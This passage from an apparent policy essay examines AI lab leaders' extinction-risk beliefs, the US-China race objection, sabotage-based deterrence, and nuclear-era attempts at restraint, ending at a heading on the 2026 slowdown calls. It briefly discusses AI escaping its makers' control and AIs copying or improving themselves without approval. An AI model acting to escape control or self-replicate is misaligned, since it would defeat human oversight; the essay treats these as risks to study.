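Surveys give a better idea of how common such views are. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, about 15 percent of those they contacted. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), they report that the median respondent saw a 5 percent chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more.

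The wording of the question affected the answers more than it should have. The median rose to 10 percent when the question asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, although loss of control is only one way AI could cause it. The numbers are therefore better read as signs of serious concern than as careful estimates. Researchers also disagreed about how fast AI should advance. About 35 percent thought slower progress over the next five years would be best for humanity's future, 27 percent preferred the current pace and 38 percent wanted faster progress.

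Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, have been far less worried. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent. The median among the AI experts who took part was 3 percent. However, superforecasters have no record of predicting extinctions, and those in the tournament thought an AI was very unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two labs' systems did so in July 2025.

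Both studies predate the advances of 2026, so they are poor evidence of what the same people would answer after them. They do suggest that the heads of the labs are, if anything, more worried than most of their profession. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped make modern AI possible, has given a figure of 10 to 20 percent, close to Musk's. Yoshua Bengio considers even a 1 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, so he thinks the exact figure hardly matters (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*).

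### Whether the fear is sincere

Warning that AI might end the world can be good for an AI company's business. It makes the product sound powerful, and it can encourage strict regulation, which can burden small competitors more than large ones. Many people called Hubinger's post "fear marketing" because Anthropic was weeks away from going public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion. According to Axios, New York legislator Alex Bores pointed out that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to push for the opposite, and that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

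Altman and Musk wrote to each other about the threat in 2015, years before OpenAI had customers, which counts against the marketing theory. If a company used fear only to sell products, it would presumably want its executives to sound more frightened in public than in private, but Coxon said they sounded more frightened in private. Coxon's account is secondhand and names no executives, but Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, said much the same. The marketing theory also doesn't explain the warnings from Hinton and Bengio, who have no chatbot to sell. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had paid for research into the inner workings of AI models for years while the research had no commercial value. This is better evidence than a speech because it cost the company money, although the research also helped its reputation.

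OpenAI's lobbying, which Bores cites, is a good reason to doubt the company's appeals for regulation, but a weaker reason to doubt that its leaders fear superintelligence. A company's leaders can fear the technology and still fight a law that would slow the company down, especially if they think the law wouldn't restrain its rivals.

Self-interest may do more to shape the leaders' other beliefs. A leader profits from believing that AI is dangerous only if they also believe that their own lab should build it. One commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* suggested that Musk and probably Altman sincerely think they are doing the best thing for humanity, because people tend to believe what suits them.

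### Believing in the danger and racing anyway

Four of the five leaders accept that AI could cause human extinction but are still racing to build it. The fifth, Zuckerberg, treats the danger as secondary but does not dismiss it.

| Leader | View of the danger | Main reasons for building AI |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Probably the greatest threat to humanity (2015) | Nobody can stop it, and Google should not be first |
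| Amodei | 25 percent chance of a very bad outcome (2025) | It is inevitable, the benefits are huge and his lab is more careful |
| Hassabis | Above zero and probably not negligible (2025) | The benefits are huge |
| Musk | Up to 20 percent | He does not trust others to control it |
| Zuckerberg | Less worrying than concentrated power (2026) | The benefits are huge, and wide access keeps people safe |

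More evidence of danger might still change Zuckerberg's mind, or persuade Amodei that it is time for stronger government action. For the others, it would mostly confirm what they already say. Their belief that they can make AI safe themselves is easier to challenge. Brockman's three years ended in January 2021, and in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

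Even a leader who gave up that belief might not quit. In the earlier calculation, where losing is worth 0.8 and the chance of winning is even, a leader who puts the risk at 25 percent gains from quitting only if it lowers the risk below about 16 percent. At Musk's figure of 20 percent, the risk would have to fall below 10 percent. Leaders who expect their rivals to carry on just as dangerously do not think quitting could lower the risk that much.

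## The objection that China would not slow down

Even if every American lab agreed to slow down, Chinese labs might carry on. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised this objection on 8 September 2026. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios, adding that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that President Trump ruled out a slowdown for the same reason.

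Dario Amodei made a narrower version of the objection that month, while calling for a slowdown. Bauschard (2026) quotes and criticizes it in *The Race to What?*. Amodei argued that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If those projects got ahead, he expected them to take risks with alignment that American companies avoid. He added that even if they kept control of their AI, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

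The objection is hard to dismiss because it applies to both dangers. An AI that escaped from a Chinese lab would threaten Americans as much as one that escaped from an American lab, and an AI that obeyed its makers could give China enormous power. Bessent uses the objection to reject any pause, whereas Amodei's version allows one that lasts no longer than the American lead.

### How far behind Chinese models are

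Estimates of that lead vary. In April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood told a congressional committee that people generally considered China's best AI about seven months behind America's. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap might reach nine months.

Between those dates, some measures showed the gap almost closing. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, found that Chinese models trailed US models in performance by 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent.

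The latest scores show a much wider gap between Chinese and American models. On 8 December, China's best model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, 18 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap was only 4 points, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) ("Chinese models all drop out of the top ten. Has the US-China AI gap widened again?"). The gap grew partly because the index now gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex agent tasks, where Chinese models are weaker.

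Seven to nine months is a rough estimate, because points do not convert reliably into months. In a little over a month, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1. Gaining 18 points would take about three months at the American rate and more than a year and a half at the Chinese rate. The estimate also leaves out models that labs have not released. Bauschard adds that a country can lead in models but trail in robotics or manufacturing, which matter at least as much for a fleet of drones.

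### Chips and copying

America's lead in computing power is larger. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts it at about nine to one. A single leading American lab might have 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks could make the American lab's research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable.

American export controls on advanced chips help maintain this advantage. Kyle Chan told the April hearing that Chinese labs also suffer from weaker domestic chips and too little capital, and have responded by getting more out of the chips they have. But the controls have been inconsistent. The United States let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, then tightened its restrictions just before Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders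 Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Chinese labs also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that both large and small Chinese labs do this, but how much they depend on it is unclear. *America First*, a newsletter essay, suggests measuring what share of foreign releases builds on the public abilities of American models. If the share is high, an American slowdown would slow China too, though the essay calls this speculation. The gap widened in late 2026, after American companies had made distillation harder. That fits the idea, but the chip shortage and the new test could also explain the wider gap.

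Parrack warns that China could wipe out much of the American lead overnight by stealing a leading model, and that American labs are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state.

### How much delay a lead can buy

Suppose American labs need another year of full-speed work to reach AGI, and Chinese labs are seven months behind and equally fast. The Chinese labs would then reach AGI in 19 months. American labs could spread their year of work over the same 19 months, either by stopping for seven months or by working at 63 percent of full speed. Either way, they would gain seven months for safety research and use up their whole lead.

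If Chinese labs are slower, the same lead allows a longer delay. The table shows, in months, the longest delay before Chinese labs catch up. The last column uses Parrack's ratio of 1.9.

| American lead | China equally fast | China at 80% of American speed | China at 53% of American speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 | 12 | 24 |
| 9 months | 9 | 14 | 28 |
| 12 months | 12 | 18 | 34 |
| 24 months | 24 | 33 | 56 |

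In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for work on alignment. A seven-month lead over an equally fast rival gives a little over half of one year. The last column is more encouraging but probably too optimistic, because copying and efficient methods have so far kept Chinese labs closer than their chips alone would suggest. Anthropic wants the government to close loopholes in the chip controls and deter distillation. It thinks this could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, according to a summary by gu-log (2026).

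A mild slowdown shrinks a lead much more gradually. If American labs work at 90 percent of full speed and Chinese labs are equally fast, the lead shrinks by 1.2 months a year, so a seven-month lead lasts almost six years. In 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that the rules safety advocates were asking for would cost perhaps 1 or 2 percent. If that means lost speed, labs would lose about four to seven days a year. Parrack adds that labs might lose no time overall by working at a steadier pace, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks or months.

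Using up the whole lead would be risky, because the two countries would then be level just before AGI, when *Racing to the Precipice* predicts the deepest cuts in safety. Keeping two months in reserve would reduce a seven-month delay to five.

Even so, competition with China is a weak justification for the race among American labs. A lab three months ahead of its American competitors can delay only three months before they catch up, but a common rule for all of them would allow a delay of seven months. Bessent's conclusion follows only if America's lead over China is close to zero or too valuable to give up for safety.

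### What Chinese officials, companies and scientists say

For a longer delay, American labs would need Chinese labs to slow down too. In its first official response, China's government dismissed the September calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar reports. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt the global governance of AI. But the calls included Amodei's essay, which had described a Chinese lead as a grave danger and proposed a slowdown that would keep America ahead, so China's response does not show that it would reject a slowdown on equal terms.

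Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to warn each other of serious incidents. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The plan contained no commitment to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

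When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen in November, Xi called for joint work on AI safety and for keeping the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi committed China to very little, but because Trump refuses to slow down, China has not had to say whether it would match an American slowdown. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged American officials to raise both loss of control and the pace of development in talks with China, since they had little to lose by asking.

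Chinese companies describe their ambitions much as American ones do. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that his company's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI only a starting point on the way to superintelligence.

Some prominent Chinese scientists also fear losing control of AI. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In March 2024, Zhang and the computer scientist Andrew Yao joined Western colleagues in Beijing in declaring that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Both statements show that the argument has reached influential people in China, but neither binds any company there.

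### Whether China's government is racing to AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He found no support for it in Chinese officials' public statements or in evidence about investment. *Against racing to AGI* adds that in a real race, governments would spend far more on the most advanced models, researchers would not move freely between countries, and companies would not publish their models for anyone to download.

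American policy, by contrast, treated AI as a race early on. The United States imposed sweeping export controls in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the controls stemmed partly from a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

Skeptics can answer that a secret program would leave few public traces and that much of this evidence predates the advances of 2026. China's government could also change its mind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants America to keep a strong lead, wrote in 2024 that China would have a clear path to being competitive "once the CCP wakes up to AGI" (Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*).

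The objection does not depend on the Chinese government's intentions, because private Chinese companies a few months behind would overtake American labs that stopped for long enough. Intentions matter more for whether an agreement is possible, because a government that isn't trying to reach AGI first gives up less by agreeing to wait.

### Why a race between states might defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race also make it dangerous. People who want America to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, a country that is about to lose has a strong reason to attack before its rival finishes. Haste could also lead to loss of control over the system, and even if it did not, whoever controlled the system could use it against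 their own country's democracy.

*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, begins with a prisoner's dilemma and corrects its payoffs. The paper lowers the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because haste increases several kinds of catastrophic risk, and alignment would solve only one of them. It lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a small lead may not bring dominance. A country might need to be many generations of AI ahead, and its rival could steal its models or sabotage its data centers before then. The payoffs become:

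| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

With these numbers, racing never gives A less than holding back, and it gives A more if B races, although the paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. The case for restraint therefore depends on the paper's claim that a country makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself. If B is certain to race when A does, A gets 1 by racing. A then does better to hold back if this gives B more than a one in three chance of holding back too. The paper also notes that extinction may be much worse than losing to a rival, which would strengthen the case for restraint.

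In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), the same two philosophers and Matthew Rendall stress the danger of war. The other two risks are that the rival wins the race and that everyone loses control of AI. Governments can count missiles but can't measure an AI's abilities the same way, so each side might overestimate its chances in a war. Fear of falling behind might also lead weaker states to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. The three admit that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and that they would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over it, but think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

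Aschenbrenner replies that a close race is the most dangerous kind, so a comfortable lead makes everyone safer. The leader could use some of its lead to work on alignment, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues answer that China might not wait quietly while America built an overwhelming advantage. They also doubt that the Trump administration would use the lead for safety, and Trump's refusal to slow down supports that doubt. If the leader won't slow down, its lead gives researchers no extra time to work on alignment.

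### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to restrain a rival without trusting it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang now leads AI at Meta. Their scheme is called mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. No state would try to build superintelligence, because it could expect its rivals to sabotage the project if it came close, first secretly, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with strikes on its data centers.

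*Against racing to AGI* takes the idea seriously as a way to gain time but finds several weaknesses. As chips and methods improve, developers may eventually stop needing large data centers, leaving rivals without an obvious target. Better security could also make secret sabotage and cyberattacks fail. Missiles would then be the only threat, and a government might fire them at a data center because it wrongly believed its rival was training a forbidden system there.

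Deterrence also works only if each government believes its rival fears superintelligence enough to attack. A government that dismisses the danger as "fearmongering" may not expect an attack, so the threat might not deter it.

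## Attempts to persuade leaders, from nuclear weapons to AI

Persuasion is an alternative to threats, and people tried it in the nuclear race long before anyone tried it on AI labs. Letters and diaries from 1939 and the 1980s show what influenced some of the people who could have slowed that race.

### Szilard's request for secrecy

In January 1939, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee from the Nazis living in New York, learned that scientists in Germany had split the uranium atom. If each split released more than one neutron, a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb, might be possible. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing about fission. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" but later agreed to delay a paper because two colleagues outvoted him.

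Szilard also needed the cooperation of Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was doing similar experiments. Szilard's first letter in their surviving correspondence, dated 2 February, was only a precaution, and in it he promised to cable if the Americans decided anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris about his own experiments without mentioning secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and the French published their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

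The full proposal reached Paris at the end of March. Under it, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would share results privately. They would still send papers to journals, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts. Joliot-Curie cabled back that his opinion was "to publish now".

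Weart lists the French team's reasons. They believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. They feared they could lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power if someone else published first, and they doubted that everyone would honor a pact that seemed to come from two refugees. A mistaken American news report had also convinced them that the main result was already public. Later that April, Joliot-Curie wrote to Szilard that he understood the reasons for delay and agreed with a pact in principle, but that it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to do the research. Many heads of AI labs now take a similar position.

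On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research.

Physicists succeeded in keeping research secret a year later, as German troops overran France. Gregory Breit, a physicist on a committee of the National Research Council, asked American journal editors to send him papers on uranium before printing them, and promised that authors would eventually get credit for the original date. Within weeks he and his colleagues controlled everything published on the subject in the United States, without any order from the government. Fermi had already reluctantly agreed to withhold his finding that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that it could be used in a reactor. German scientists wrongly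 concluded that carbon would not work and switched to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of.

Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because the war had made the danger obvious and a few editors could enforce the rule. But his task was easier than persuading AI labs, because he needed no promise from Germany. American physicists kept secrets to stay ahead in a race, whereas AI labs would have to give up some of their progress.

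### What moved Reagan and Gorbachev

On 10 October 1983, President Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. Craig (2023) argues in *The Day After* that the film and other events of that fall led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day supports a weaker claim. The film left him "greatly depressed", but he concluded that the country must do everything it could both to have a deterrent and to prevent a nuclear war. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 18 November, Reagan called the film propaganda and planned to say that it showed "why we must keep on doing what we're doing".

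Reagan already believed that nobody could win a nuclear war before he saw the film. Officials prepared a briefing for him in February 1982 that predicted up to 80 million American losses in a Soviet attack, according to History News Network's *Reagan's Nuclear War Briefing Declassified*. That April, Reagan (1982) said on the radio that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". He told antinuclear protesters that he was with them, but rejected the freeze on nuclear weapons that many of them wanted because he thought the Soviet Union was ahead. *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (Lettow, 2006) traces his hatred of these weapons to 1945, when his film studio stopped him from taking part in an antinuclear rally. Reagan also believed that an arms race would force the Soviet Union to accept deep cuts, so his fear of nuclear war gave him a reason to build more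 weapons.

Reagan's view of the Soviet leaders changed more clearly. In diary entries posted by the National Security Archive (2013), he wrote on 18 November 1983 that they were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them it had no such intention. By June 1984 he thought "maybe they are scared of us" and wanted to meet their leader.

Historians disagree about why. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and a British agent inside Soviet intelligence reported that Moscow was alarmed. Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) quotes Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, as saying of the president that "it did bother him" that the Soviets could think him capable of striking first. Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that Soviet leaders never believed the exercise was cover for an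 attack. Both accounts could be right, since Reagan could have reacted to a fear that Soviet leaders did not have.

Historians also disagree about what ended the arms race. Lettow stresses American pressure, including Reagan's missile defense plan. Leffler (2018), in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War*, gives more weight to Reagan's empathy and his wish to abolish nuclear weapons, which reassured the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Leffler quotes a close aide to Gorbachev who thought the American buildup had perhaps played no role at all, but concedes that many other Soviet officials said the opposite.

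Soviet leaders had agreed since the 1970s that nobody could win a nuclear war, according to Zubok's *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*. They still kept building weapons because they wanted to match the American arsenal and, if possible, surpass it. Gorbachev felt more strongly about nuclear war than his predecessors did, and refused to press the nuclear button even in a drill. He also wanted to spend less on the military and more on the civilian economy. The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in April 1986 then showed his colleagues what radioactive fallout could do to their own country.

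Later that year, the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections in an arms control agreement for the first time. In October, Reagan and Gorbachev nearly agreed to abolish all nuclear weapons, but the deal collapsed because Reagan would not limit tests of his missile defense. In December 1987, they signed a treaty that eliminated their medium-range missiles and allowed inspectors to verify compliance.

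Soviet leaders had kept up the arms race for years even though they believed a nuclear war would be suicidal. That belief may have been necessary for the treaty, but it was not enough. Reagan also had to see the other side as frightened, Gorbachev had to want to spend the arms race money on something else, and both needed a way to catch cheating.

### Why nuclear restraint was easier

Everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but nobody has seen an AI take control from its makers. Two governments owned nearly all the world's nuclear warheads, while the head of an AI lab has several competitors. Gorbachev could overrule his generals, and by the end of 1988 he had replaced almost the entire military leadership. The head of a lab answers to investors who can replace him. Inspectors could also count missiles and watch workers destroy them, whereas a lab can train a dangerous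 model in a building that looks like any other data center.

AI lab leaders also hope to gain an enormous amount from building the technology they fear, whereas neither Reagan nor Gorbachev expected to gain anything from a nuclear war. Each of the two could also keep enough weapons to deter the other while the arsenals shrank.

Tegmark still finds the nuclear comparison encouraging. In a July 2026 Democracy Now! interview, *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he pointed out that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter made nuclear deals with very little trust because both wanted to avoid a war. He thinks that China's government would never let a Chinese company build something able to overthrow it, and that China and the United States therefore have a similar interest in keeping AI under control. The example shows that rivals can reach agreements with little trust, but Brezhnev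 and Carter were limiting weapons that each government could count from satellites.

### Appeals to the AI labs

The best-known early appeal was an open letter calling for a pause, which the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. Altman agreed that more caution was needed but said the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. He also said OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, so he gave up nothing by agreeing. Musk signed the letter in the same month that he registered xAI.

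That September, Tegmark told the Guardian that many executives had privately wanted a pause but felt trapped by their competitors. He named nobody, and an executive risks nothing by agreeing with a campaigner in private. But his report fits what Joliot-Curie wrote to Szilard, and it suggests that the letter failed mainly because it gave leaders no assurance that their competitors would pause too, and less because they rejected its argument.

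The table compares the main appeals up to mid-2026.

| Appeal | Demand | Target | Response from lab leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Train nothing more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Labs, or governments if labs refused | Altman disputed the details, and no lab announced a pause |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk a global priority | Governments and the public | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed |
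| Hunger strikes, September 2025 | Stop the race, or promise to stop if the other labs did | Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Neither lab stopped, and neither leader made the promise at the time |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | Ban the development of advanced AI worldwide | Governments and the public | No lab stopped |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Governments | No head of a leading lab signed |
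| San Francisco march, March 2026 | Promise to pause if every other major lab did | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | No lab paused or promised to move first |

Leaders signed the statement with no specific demands and rejected or ignored those that would have delayed their work. Their signatures may still have mattered, because they made it harder for politicians to dismiss extinction as science fiction. In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety. But governments were already worried by the sudden success of ChatGPT, so nobody can tell how much the statement contributed.

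The hunger strikers put themselves at far greater risk than people who sign letters. Guido Reichstadter went without food outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco for about a month. In London, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind, and Trazzi stopped after about a week on medical advice. He had asked Hassabis to promise publicly to stop developing the most advanced models if the other major labs did the same, a smaller request than a pause.

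By mid-2026, Hassabis, Anthropic and OpenAI had all voiced support for a slowdown on roughly those terms. This is the closest any of the protesters' demands has come to success, but the timing does not show that protest was the cause. AI had also become much more capable, and more than 1,100 AI workers had called for the means to slow it down. A conditional promise was easier to accept than a demand to stop unilaterally.

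### How far argument changes estimates of the risk

Researchers have tested whether people who disagree about AI risk can persuade one another. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Over four months they made forecasts and wrote supporting arguments, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The organizers hoped that the two groups would converge, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they didn't. The AI experts' final median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

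People in a large tournament may not engage closely with the arguments on one subject, so in 2023 the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. In this "adversarial collaboration", they spent about two months trying to find out why they disagreed. They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a comparably severe collapse.

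| Group | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| 11 worried participants | 25% | 20% |
| 11 skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The worried group lowered its estimate by about a fifth and the skeptics raised theirs by about a fifth, but the worried group's final estimate was still more than 160 times the skeptics'. The groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years, with the skeptics putting the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 30 percent and the worried group at 40 percent. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would become powerful enough to be dangerous.

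Events may settle that disagreement better than argument. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had expected too little progress in AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their forecasts for three tests of language models, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The experts had given the scores that models achieved a 21 to 44 percent chance, and the superforecasters had given them a 7 to 20 percent chance. These results give skeptics a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but they do not show how likely such AI is to escape control.

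There were only 22 participants, and none of them ran an AI lab. Their reluctance to change their minds would be more discouraging if lab leaders were skeptics. Amodei puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 25 percent, the same figure the worried group started with, though he may define such an outcome differently. That group's final estimate was lower, so persuading him to adopt it would have made him less worried.

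### Who can put pressure on a leader

Other people can still influence how a leader responds to a danger the leader already accepts. A private talk lets an executive admit doubts without alarming investors, but rivals never hear the admission, so it gives them no reason to slow down. Szilard's first approach, a private letter to Joliot-Curie, had this weakness because Joliot-Curie could not tell whether it represented anyone but Szilard.

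Employees have more power, because a lab cannot easily replace its best researchers. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees protested a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, the company decided not to renew it. That contract was a small part of Google's business, however, whereas AGI is the main purpose of several labs. Staff can also protect a leader. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days. The board had accused him of a lack of candor, not recklessness, but any board that wanted to slow a lab down would have to expect similar resistance from staff and investors with a financial stake in its success.

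Investors could refuse to fund a lab without proper safeguards. They have a selfish reason to refuse if an accident would destroy the lab. But those who own shares in only one lab lose money if it slows down alone. An investor with shares in several labs loses less when one overtakes another, and might prefer that they all slow down.

Public pressure can work indirectly. The nuclear freeze movement did not persuade Reagan to accept a freeze, but its ideas reached Gorbachev through scientists. Zubok cites the historian Matthew Evangelista, who credits antinuclear campaigners with the idea for the Soviet halt to nuclear tests that began in July 1985, and with keeping it going until February 1987 although the United States refused to join. Gorbachev wanted the Western public's approval, so the campaigners had something to offer him. AI protesters have less to offer a chief executive unless customers,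 employees or voters take their side.

A law could assure executives who privately want a pause that their competitors will pause too. In the Democracy Now! interview, Tegmark argued for treating AI companies like restaurants and drug makers, which must meet safety standards before they can sell anything. But campaigners must then persuade politicians, who have their own rivals. When asked about tighter controls that July, Trump said he did not want to restrict American companies and come second to China.

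### How a warning can backfire

Trump's reason was the size of the stakes. "Whoever wins with AI is going to win," he said, and he called it "bigger than anything ever was". Tegmark replied that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose, along with everyone else. The two men agree that AI will be enormously powerful but disagree about whether its owner will control it. Persuading a politician only that AI will be powerful therefore gives that politician a reason to race.

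Szilard's career is the clearest early example. In the summer of 1939, after his plan for secrecy had failed, he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt to warn that Germany might build an atomic bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017), the letter led to the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first one. Germany never came close. The museum also recounts that in the spring of 1945 Szilard took his concerns about the bomb to James Byrnes, the incoming secretary of state, and failed to persuade him. It was reasonable to fear a German bomb in 1939, but the project continued even after that fear proved unfounded.

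Warnings about AI have had similar effects. Fear of what Google might do with AGI helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, and people who thought OpenAI was not careful enough left to found Anthropic. In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about superintelligence, had perhaps done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the claim about DeepMind has some basis, since Yudkowsky's institute ran the conference where DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors.

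A small change to the earlier calculation for a leader with one equal rival shows how this can happen. Losing is again worth 0.8, and the rival would be just as dangerous without competition. At first the leader thinks catastrophe is 10 percent likely whoever wins, which makes racing worth 0.81 and stopping worth 0.72. The leader then hears a convincing warning.

| What the leader believes after the warning | Racing is worth | Stopping is worth | Advantage of racing |
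|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is 30% whoever wins | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| The risk is 30% if the rival wins but still 10% if the leader wins | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.17 |

The advantage of racing falls slightly, from 0.09 to 0.07, if leaders apply the warning to both their own lab and the rival, but it nearly doubles if they apply it only to the rival. Most founders of AI labs have heard the warnings the second way, as describing what would happen if somebody less careful built AGI first.

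Campaigners can reduce this danger by challenging a leader's confidence in their own lab, as Hubinger did when he said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. They can also ask for an agreement that covers the rival too. Joliot-Curie told Szilard in 1939 that he would accept a pact on that condition, but the Columbia physicists had already given up and asked the *Physical Review* to print their papers.

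## The lab heads who called for a slower pace in 2026

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI said publicly, within nine hours of one another, that AI development should slow down. No leading lab had paused in response to earlier appeals. These statements are therefore the best test so far of whether the people running the race can be persuaded to slow down, though their value as evidence depends largely on why the leaders spoke and what they did next.

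### From June to early September

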